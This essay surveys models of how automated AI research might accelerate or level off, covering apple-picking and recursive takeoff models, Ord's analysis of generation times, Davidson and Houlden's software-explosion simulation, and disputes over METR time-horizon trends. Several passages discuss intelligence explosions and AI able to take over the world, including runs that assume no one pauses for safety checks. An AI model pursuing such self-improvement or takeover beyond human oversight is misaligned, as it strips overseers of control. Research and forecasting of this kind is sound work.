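The switch comes after about two months' pay. Agents alone can't pick more than 40 percent of the fruit, whatever the budget. Even at the start, when the tree is full, agents that are five times as fast are worth hiring only if they can reach more than a fifth of it.

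The human alone overtakes the agents alone after about 4.4 months' pay, when 36 percent of the apples have been picked. Cunningham and Shetty suggest measuring an agent's ability by this crossover. They connect it loosely with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. From a loose reading of the evidence from March 2026, they estimate that agents are worth "about 1 week" of professional work on well-studied optimisation problems in one place and "around a month" in another. These estimates are rough, as the fourfold gap shows, and newer models have since come out.

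### Two agents and the next generation

A second batch of agents adds less than the first because half of the easy ideas within their reach are already gone. In the example, spending two months' pay on agents accomplishes as much as 2.9 months of human work, but spending another two months' pay on the same agents adds only 1.3 months' worth. A second human would add as much as the first, in the sense of removing the same percentage of the ideas that remain.

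This limit differs from the duplication that λ measures, which researchers could avoid by working one after the other. Running the same agent for longer does not let it reach higher, so even agents that cost nothing to run and ran forever would leave 60 percent of the tree unpicked, as much as one human would leave after 5.1 months. If the multiplying AI researchers in Eth and Davidson's argument have a fixed reach, a million copies would strip the low branches sooner but would not reach the higher ones.

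The model therefore predicts a jump in progress with each generation of AI rather than a lasting acceleration. After the agents finish, the human still removes 10 percent of the remaining apples each month, so the company gets a one-time saving of a little under one month's pay.

After the human works for four more months, half the apples are left, and a new AI model arrives with a reach of 60 percent. Agents are worth paying again. For 2.5 months' pay, they pick another 17 percent of the original tree, while a human would have picked 11 percent for the same money. Then they too run into diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty don't expect overall progress to show such clear steps, because companies release models often and constantly improve the software around them, and because AI also speeds up the humans. The apple-tree model also leaves out that human discoveries can bring further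 improvements within the agents' reach.

Some evidence fits this view. In a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, competitors have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since 2024. One human contribution, a new method of adjusting the model during training called Muon, saved 21 percent. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by merging two operations on the chip. In mathematics, Terence Tao, discussing the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, described AI as "knocking off the easiest of the problems". AI had helped to solve about fifty, and about six hundred remained open.

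These observations date from early 2026 or before. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which were hard by any standard. This is consistent with the model, since a new generation of systems may be able to solve much harder problems than the last. But it means that the difficulty of the problems AI can solve rose a great deal within months in at least one field. If one generation of agents stops making progress at some point, that is therefore poor evidence that the next will stop at the same point.

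### When the agents still take off

The basic model keeps the agents' reach fixed. In AI research, though, the apples are improvements to AI, so picking them extends the reach of later agents. Cunningham and Shetty include this effect in a recursive version of the model. Each generation of agents picks every apple it can reach, and the total picked so far, by agents and humans together, determines how high the next generation can reach. Nobody can build a useful agent until a minimum number of apples has been picked.

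Suppose one generation of agents reaches a centimetre higher than the last and finds some new apples there. If eating them adds 1.2 centimetres to the next generation's height, the steps grow (1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on) and the process takes off with no further human work. If eating them adds only 0.7 centimetres, the steps shrink and add up to 3.3 centimetres. In general, agents take off when the number of apples per centimetre just above their present reach, times the centimetres of height gained per apple, exceeds 1. In terms of time horizons, takeoff requires each doubling to improve the agents' research enough to cause more than one further doubling.

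Missing the threshold has worse consequences in the apple-picking model than in the Jones model. In the Jones model, AI researchers with r below 1 slow down but never stop. Apple-picking agents stop when they reach a stretch of the tree with few apples, and only human work can get them past it. If the branches above that stretch are full, the agents could then take off.

The model gives a definite mechanism for research to level off, but it doesn't predict when. Cunningham and Shetty call the recursive version a proof of concept and don't forecast a plateau. Nobody has measured how densely ideas are packed beyond the reach of current agents. The model assumes that finding one idea neither helps nor hinders the search for others. In practice, researchers learn from each success where to look next, and a discovery can open up a new line of work.

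### One S-curve after another

The standard reply to all of these arguments is that long exponential trends have often consisted of successive S-curves. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, although every method behind the trend had limits. Chip makers print circuits with light, and each wavelength can only print details down to a certain size. As one wavelength approached its limit, they moved to a shorter one, from 365 nanometres to 248, then 193 and eventually 13.5.

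Price himself allowed for this. Vitanov and Ausloos summarise him as saying that growth slows when new ideas run out and resumes when a new trend emerges. Griliches made a similar point about corn, where better hybrids would raise a district's ceiling. He described hybrid corn as "a new method of innovating" because breeders used it to develop separate strains for each locality. Farmers could finish adopting the first hybrids while breeders were still working on the next.

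However, the reply holds only if the next curve arrives on time. Suppose each new method eventually performs ten times as well as the one before. If a new method comes every 5 years, performance grows by an average of 58 percent a year. If one comes every 10 years, growth drops to 26 percent. If the gaps keep lengthening, from 5 years to 10 and then 20, growth is slower than exponential even though every method brings the same tenfold gain. Each method must also multiply performance by a similar factor, because growth would be only linear if each added the same fixed amount.

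The faster software efficiency grows, the sooner researchers exhaust each method and need a new one. If efficiency doubles every six months and each new method allows a tenfold gain, they need a new method every 20 months. If automation cuts the doubling time to one month, they need one about every 100 days. AI researchers might keep up if they can invent new methods as readily as they improve old ones. If they can't, people will have to invent the methods at a human pace, and automated research will quickly exhaust each one and then stall until the next. Efficiency would then rise in steps, at an average rate that depends on human inventors.

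Moore's law is also a selective example, because people remember the trends that new technologies kept going. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from under 1 megahertz in 1971 to nearly 4 gigahertz in 2004. Then the chips began to run too hot, and no method of cooling or redesigning them restored the old pace. In the two decades since, top speeds have not doubled. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only when a program can divide its work among them.

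## The case for a speed-up followed by a levelling-off

Automated research could speed up at first and level off later, so predictions of a speed-up and of a levelling-off are compatible. Ord works out how a single curve could include both phases. He starts from a gap in the usual mathematics, which tends to treat all growth faster than exponential as reaching infinity on a definite date. He then considers how long each round of improvement takes, which suggests where the acceleration would end.

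### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Under the rule dA/dt = kA·log(A), growth speeds up forever but A never reaches infinity. The logarithm of A, written B, grows at a speed equal to A's percentage growth rate, which the rule sets at k·log(A), or kB. B therefore grows exponentially, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date. If A starts at 10 and its number of zeros doubles every year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10 million billion after four.

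A general test separates this kind of growth from the hyperbolic kind. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes the time dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives the date of infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If A's successive doubling times add up to a finite total, A becomes infinite at a finite date, t*. This happens on a hyperbolic curve. Under the A·log(A) rule, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date.

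Ord thinks the rule could describe real research if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that total. But duplicated work, or ideas becoming harder to find, could easily break this relationship. In smooth equations, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and Ord would have treated it as a minor case if research were a smooth process.

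### Improvement in rounds

A smooth equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. But an AI company has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this delay to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI research, each step can take months.

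Growth in rounds follows a different rule, in which the level after the next round is the present level plus a gain:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Suppose the level, A, starts at 2 and each round adds A² to it. In the continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity halfway through the first round. In discrete rounds, A grows from 2 to 6, then 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 11 trillion, but it is still finite after any number of rounds because it equals its starting level plus finitely many finite gains.

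A can therefore become infinite only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and for that the generation time has to shrink towards zero. It also has to shrink fast enough. Here is the number of rounds completed by a given year, if the first round takes 12 months:

| Year | Every round takes 12 months | Round n takes 12/n months | Each round takes half as long as the last | Half as long, but never under 1 month |
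|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | infinitely many | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 82 | infinitely many | 41 |
| 10 | 10 | 12,366 | infinitely many | 101 |

In the 12/n column, the generation time approaches zero, and by year 10 a round takes less than an hour, but the count stays finite on every date.

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Both conditions must hold, so even enormous gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. For example, a system that multiplies its level by 2^A in every round never reaches infinity if the generation time in round n shrinks as 1/n. But a system that gains only 1/n in round n reaches it when the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01. This takes about a century if the first round lasts a year.

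Doubling times are a poor guide to whether the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, is getting shorter. If a company's yearly releases improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4 and 16, its doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then 3, but each round still takes a year. If monthly growth rates rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, and kept climbing at that pace, AI capability (A) would grow about 1,300-fold in the first year and 3 trillion-fold in two. Many people would call that an explosion, but A would still be finite at every date. Ord suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, since these can't be worked out from measures of capability.

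### From acceleration to a faster exponential

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and developing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but such fast improvement loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold while the underlying model stays the same will soon run out of useful changes. Eth and Davidson's answer to slow training, using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, would work only until the runs reached a minimum length.

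Once the generation time stops falling, the result depends on the gain per round. A fixed amount per round gives growth along a straight line, and a fixed percentage gives an exponential, with a much shorter doubling time than human researchers achieved. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible and divides the resulting history into four phases. The numbers in this table are an invented example in which every round doubles A and the ceiling is a million times the level at which the speed-up begins:

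| Phase | What happens | Example | Duration | A at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Humans do the research and growth is exponential | Each round takes 6 months | years | 1 |
| 1 | AI takes over the work and rounds get shorter, so growth accelerates | Each round takes 20 percent less time than the last | 20 months | 256 |
| 2 | Rounds cannot get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, at machine speed | Each round takes 1 month | 9 months | 100,000 |
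| 3 | The ceiling bends the curve into an S | Growth slows and dies away | 6 months | 900,000 |

At the human pace, A would have grown 57-fold in these 35 months. Measuring progress would give good evidence of acceleration in the first year of phase 1 and equally good evidence of a plateau at the end of phase 3. Absolute progress is fastest about 32 months in, and three months later A is near its ceiling.

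The weakest step is the fixed percentage gain per round, which Ord assumes rather than derives. The gains could grow as each generation adds more AI labour, or shrink as ideas get harder to find, so growth in phase 2 may be faster or slower than exponential. Ord accepts this but still expects distinct phases, so long as the generation time reaches its floor before A nears its ceiling. If the ceiling is low, research could go straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

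The speed-up also doesn't have to be large to matter. If AI made research only ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

### Where the ceiling could be

Writers on intelligence explosions often assume that the climb would end only at the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists several lower places where it could stop. From roughly the lowest to the highest, they are:

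- Flaws in the AI system that starts the process. Its successors may be unable to get past them.
- Training data. Existing data lack much of what people know but can't put into words, or know only from the situation they work in.
- The present type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may do far less with a given amount of computing power than the best possible program of any kind.
- The present type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
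- Resources. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

A system might also stop improving before it reaches any of these limits because it becomes too large and complicated to improve. The equations represent this as a drag term, g(A), subtracted from the growth term: dA/dt = f(A) − g(A). The drag starts out tiny, and A stops rising at the level where g(A) equals f(A).

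In a software intelligence explosion the chips are fixed, so the first three ceilings could limit progress early. The data ceiling looks the nearest for many skills, though its height probably differs from skill to skill. Much recent AI progress came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed where no such check exists. AI research offers many checkable results, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model does on a test, so the loop could keep going after progress in, say, management had stalled.

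In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord compared an AI that became superintelligent inside a data centre to a brilliant new graduate. The AI might be the best applicant for an entry-level job in any field and still be a poor choice to run Apple, because it would lack the necessary relationships and experience of the company. He guessed that reaching senior level would take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

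The algorithmic ceiling could be the first limit reached if progress depends on rare new ideas. Ord told Wiblin that much depends on whether AI research mostly needs small tweaks that each improve the score, which current systems may manage, or ideas on the scale of connectionism, the proposal to build intelligence from networks of simple units. He had not seen AI produce an idea on that scale. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which weakens his point, although proving a known conjecture is different from finding a new approach to AI.

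He thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. His median date is 2038 for AI that is capable of taking over the world and has at least doubled the pace of science and technology. He gave these views four months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

### A simulation with a built-in ceiling

Ord doesn't date his phases. The most detailed estimate of how much progress would happen before the ceiling is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They start from the point when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that from then on computing power stays constant and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality.

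Their program is only a few lines long. It doubles software again and again and works out how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to research, counting only research labour and not computing power for experiments. As before, progress accelerates when r is above 1. The exponent p measures how much a bigger workforce raises the pace. At p = 0.3, twice as many AI researchers make progress 1.23 times as fast. To build in the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden subtract the same small amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

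The program needs four inputs, and for each the authors chose a range and a middle value:

- The jump in the speed of software progress when AI takes over, between 2-fold and 32-fold, with 8-fold in the middle. In a survey, five AI researchers put the speed-up of AI progress as a whole at 2-fold to 20-fold. Their average answer implies about 10-fold for software alone. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. The authors went lower because earlier, weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.
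- The starting value of r, between 0.4 and 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They began with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software. Adjustments for new abilities and for improvements after training raised it to 4, and adjustments for fixed hardware and shrinking returns brought it back down to 1.2.
- The exponent p, between 0.15 and 0.6, with 0.3 in the middle.
- The distance to the limits of software, between 6 and 16 powers of ten, with 11 in the middle.

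The distance is the hardest to estimate, and the authors do it in two steps. A human brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate research will take 10^28 operations to train, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient than a person. Since both figures are uncertain, they allow between 2 and 6 powers of ten for catching up with the brain. Then they list the ways in which software could learn better than a brain does:

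| Possible gain over human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Far more training data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 |
| Only data that matter for the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from physical constraints such as slow nerve signals | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of what makes some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
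| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 |

The largest entry is based on the rule that a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for each of its adjustable connections. A brain has about 100 trillion connections but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. By that rule, it gets about two million times too little data, though nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

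The low estimates multiply to a factor of about 7,000, or about 4 powers of ten, and the high ones to about 100 trillion, or 14 powers of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 powers of ten because some gains may appear in the list twice. Adding the 2 to 6 powers of ten needed to match the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. In recent years, better software and more computing power have together added about one power of ten a year, so Davidson and Houlden interpret the total as 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

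The authors drew inputs at random from these ranges, ran the program many times and counted how often several years of AI progress fitted into one. They also ran a retraining variant, in which part of every gain goes into shorter training runs, and a gradual variant, in which AI speeds up research little by little before full automation.

| Version | At least 3 years of progress in one year | At least 10 years in one year | At least 10 years in four months |
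|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 14% |
| Gradual | 59% | 32% | 24% |

The authors conclude that a software explosion will probably squeeze more than three years of progress into one and is somewhat unlikely to squeeze in more than ten. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first ChatGPT. The authors rule out thirty years in one unless AI finds a radically new approach. In the gradual variant, though, the chance of ten years in one is almost a third, which is high for an outcome they call somewhat unlikely. That variant assumes a higher r and a more distant ceiling, which probably explains most of the difference.

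In the equations, the ceiling also begins to slow progress early. If r starts at 1.2 and falls evenly to zero, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings, and progress slows for the other five sixths. With all four inputs at their middle values, software at first doubles about every 11 days, and the pace rises by only about another quarter before it falls. The first year brings roughly four years of progress. Halfway to the ceiling, a doubling takes more than a month. Most of the speed in this case therefore comes from the jump at the start, and little comes from the feedback loop.

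That early slowdown depends on how the simulation models the ceiling. On a logistic curve, growth at a tenth of the ceiling is still 90 percent as fast as it would be with no ceiling. In the simulation's middle case, by the time software reaches a tenth of the ceiling, each doubling takes more than five times as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns could instead collapse far below the ceiling or hold up until just before it. They also set no minimum generation time. Even their retraining variant lets training runs shrink indefinitely, so Ord's phase 2 cannot appear in it.

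### Is the output more precise than the inputs?

The paper lists "garbage in, garbage out" among its limitations, calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and asks readers to trust at most one significant figure. Some readers still thought it looked far more rigorous than its evidence allowed. One asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3 to 30 times as much as the brain's and not 300 or 3 million times. Known physical limits hardly restrict the number. This reader worried that people who saw only the headline probabilities would assume someone had measured the quantities behind them.

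Davidson agreed that the learning-algorithm entry stood for all the improvements nobody had thought of and was especially ungrounded. He had arrived at such figures by asking knowledgeable people to guess and having others review the guesses, and he accepted that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the range in the simulation. But he defended the simulation because it helped him understand what his own guesses implied and let critics enter theirs. When one critic suggested a higher ceiling, he raised the upper limit by six orders of magnitude and ran the program again. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points.

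The rerun shows that the objection damages the ten-year result more than the three-year one. Making three years of progress in one year depends mostly on the initial jump, which is supported by at least some surveys and a few independent calculations. Making ten years of progress in one year also requires a distant ceiling, and the only evidence for that is the list of guesses. The 20 percent figure for ten years is therefore best read as a record of what the authors believed in 2025.

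### How much the height of the ceiling affects the date

A wide range of possible ceilings might seem to make any date for the plateau hopeless. But growth that doubles at a steady pace covers a factor of ten in only 3.3 doublings. On a logistic curve, the inflection point comes after

log₂(K/A₀ − 1) doublings

where A₀ is today's level and the doubling time is the one at the start of the curve. A ceiling ten times higher therefore delays the inflection by about 3.3 doublings, which is 20 months if software efficiency doubles every six months.

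| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Doublings until the inflection point | Wait if A doubles every 6 months | Wait if A doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 19 months | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 years | 10 months |
| 1 million | 20 | 10 years | 20 months |
| 10^11 | 37 | 18 years | 3 years |
| 10^16 | 53 | 27 years | 4.4 years |

The highest ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's range is ten billion times the lowest. Going from the lowest to the highest delays the inflection by almost 17 years if the doubling time is six months, but by less than three years if it is one month. A mistake about the doubling time matters more, because halving it halves the entire wait for the inflection, whatever the ceiling.

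If growth accelerates on the way up, the height of the ceiling has even less effect on when research levels off. On a hyperbolic curve with p = 1.2 that starts at one doubling a year, growing from 1,000 to 10,000 times the starting level takes eight months, and growing from one million to ten million times takes two. The height still greatly affects what AI can do once research has levelled off.

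The formula holds only if the ceiling slows growth late, as a logistic ceiling does. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, growth starts to slow much earlier, but the ceiling's height again has little effect on when this happens. With the other inputs at their middle values, the percentage growth rate peaks about three months after full automation if the ceiling is 6 powers of ten away, and about six months after if it is 16 powers of ten away.

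## Can the record so far tell an exponential from an S-curve?

Take an S-curve that starts at 1 and has its ceiling at 1,000, and an exponential with the same start and the same initial growth rate. Since A/(K − A) grows exponentially on an S-curve, we can work out where the exponential is whenever the S-curve passes a given level:

| S-curve | Share of the ceiling | Exponential at the same moment | Exponential ahead by |
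|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 111 | 11% |
| 200 | 20% | 250 | 25% |
| 500 | 50% | 999 | a factor of 2 |
| 800 | 80% | 3,996 | a factor of 5 |

If the doubling time starts at four months, the S-curve takes 27 months to reach 100 and another 13 to reach 500. For more than two years, an observer would have to measure capability to within about 10 percent to notice the bend.

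Real measurements are much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An exponential forecast of 60 hours, five times the estimate, would still have been inside that interval. In the table, the S-curve drops to a fifth of the exponential only when it reaches 80 percent of its ceiling.

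Measuring many models helps, but METR tests them on the same tasks, so their errors aren't independent and the extra measurements help less than independent ones would. Researchers also have to estimate the matching exponential's growth rate from the same measurements, and an exponential with a slightly lower rate can fit the first part of the bend. The ceiling is even harder to estimate, because when a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is at 100, one with a ceiling of 10,000 would be at only 110.

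Even a long record can fail to show that growth is about to slow. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth stopped accelerating within a decade of the forecast.

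### The dispute over time horizons

Much of the argument about the shape of AI progress concerns METR's time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they then fitted a curve to its chance of success, p:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

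Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This β is unrelated to the difficulty exponent. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks.

The 170 tasks ranged from small software chores to machine-learning problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. The horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and a straight line fitted to its logarithm explained 98 percent of the variation. Kwa and colleagues also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future, so they had no basis in their data for predicting a plateau.

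Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) refitted the data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and disagreed. They used the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). Their S-curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, and only three of the 15 models came out after that date. The S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

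That comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve predicts two minutes for a model whose true horizon is two seconds, it is off by almost six doublings on the logarithmic scale. Measured in squared minutes, that miss adds only about 4 to the total error, while missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes adds 400. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models, which lie close to a straight line. An S-curve is straightest around its inflection point, so the fit put the inflection there. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that 15 models are too few for a proper test.

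They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, two technologies multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability comes mainly from larger models and more training data. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers, became a separate target of training with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, with inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. As one part flattens, the other speeds up, so their product can look exponential. The product levels off after the last part passes its inflection point, unless a breakthrough adds another. This version of the successive S-curves argument sets a date by which the next curve has to arrive.

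Ge and colleagues wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make their own forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate forecasts of AI progress.

### How the fits have done since

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so we can estimate the ceiling of the first fit from models released around June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling those horizons shows that the ceiling must be between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by January 2026, before the paper appeared. A few weeks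 later, even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was above the ceiling.

The two-part model allowed more growth, because on 6 June 2026 its reasoning component is at half its final level and base ability is past half, so the horizon can still grow by just under a factor of four at most. Ge and colleagues' curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about 7 hours by then, so the ceiling is below 28 hours. But in METR's latest results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The second forecast has therefore probably failed too. The evidence is weaker than for the first forecast, because METR has since changed its tasks and estimated most of the human times instead of measuring them.

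The seven-month exponential has also done badly, in the other direction. The first three doubling times in this table come from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last from Faisal:

| Period | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
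| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update | 110 days | 10-fold |

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The old trend implied a little under 20, so she had allowed for some acceleration. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve can only fall. If the horizon's growth rate has almost doubled, as the table suggests, the horizon has followed neither a single logistic curve nor a single exponential. It could still level off, since the speed-up might be the accelerating phase of the history that Ord describes. The speed-up supports Ge and colleagues' general point that forecasts are fragile, although their own curves were among those that failed.

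### Tests that flatten by themselves

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours. With β at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes half of them, one with a 64-hour horizon completes 80 percent and one with a 256-hour horizon completes 94 percent. The first quadrupling of the horizon raises the score on these tasks by 30 percentage points, and the second raises it by 14.

Converting scores back into horizons can undo this flattening, but it magnifies small errors. If there are 30 such tasks, a model that completes 28 gets an estimated horizon of 224 hours, and a model that completes 29 gets 464, so one lucky success roughly doubles the estimate. If scoring mistakes make two of the tasks impossible, no model can get past 224 hours, and the measured horizon will level off however much the models improve.

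METR ran into this limit in 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used another index to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, when METR's longest task took 30 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran the later Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on its abilities. The results fitted a model roughly on trend, but might also have come from one well above it.

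METR then built a new set of tasks, many of them much longer or more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

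Models still improved on the design task. METR had rated every model of a year earlier clearly below the bar, and Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar". But a handful of ratings is too few to establish whether judgement, which automated research also needs, is improving exponentially.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On work that employees actually gave to AI, the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. The size of the gap isn't evidence about the shape of the curve, since two quantities can differ 33-fold and still double at the same pace. The growth rate is evidence, and between June and October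 2026 the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Everyday work may be on a flatter curve than METR's tasks, though four months at one company is a short record.

### Choosing the scale

Distinguishing an exponential from an S-curve also requires a unit in which equal steps mean equal gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such unit exists for AI. He compares METR's horizons, which curve upwards, with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number and rises in a nearly straight line. He regards them as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

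For its index, Epoch AI assumes that a model with capability C scores 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a test of difficulty D, where α measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of a right answer are then e^(α(C − D)), so when C rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially. The Elo ratings of chess programs have the same property.

The index's zero is also arbitrary. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then changed the scale so that it scored 150. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is 11 percent more than 150, but the percentage is meaningless. Hours do have a true zero, but Lewis doubts that they measure ability in equal steps. If they did, the increase from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

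A change of scale can remove an inflection point. The logarithm of a logistic curve rises at the rate k(1 − A/K), which falls from the start, so on a logarithmic axis the curve slows throughout. The inflection date of 6 June 2025 therefore depended on plotting the horizon in minutes rather than its logarithm. A halt in progress would depend less on the choice of scale, because a model that is no better than its predecessor shows no gain on any of these scales.

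Using two measures protects less against measurement error than it appears to. Test designers choose tasks that the best current models can almost do, and Lewis suspects that this could distort the ECI and METR's time horizons in the same way. He thinks such a shared flaw could explain why both sped up in 2024.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic addresses the narrower question of whether one company's models are improving faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the study, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

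The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval understates the uncertainty. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the speed-up an illusion, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

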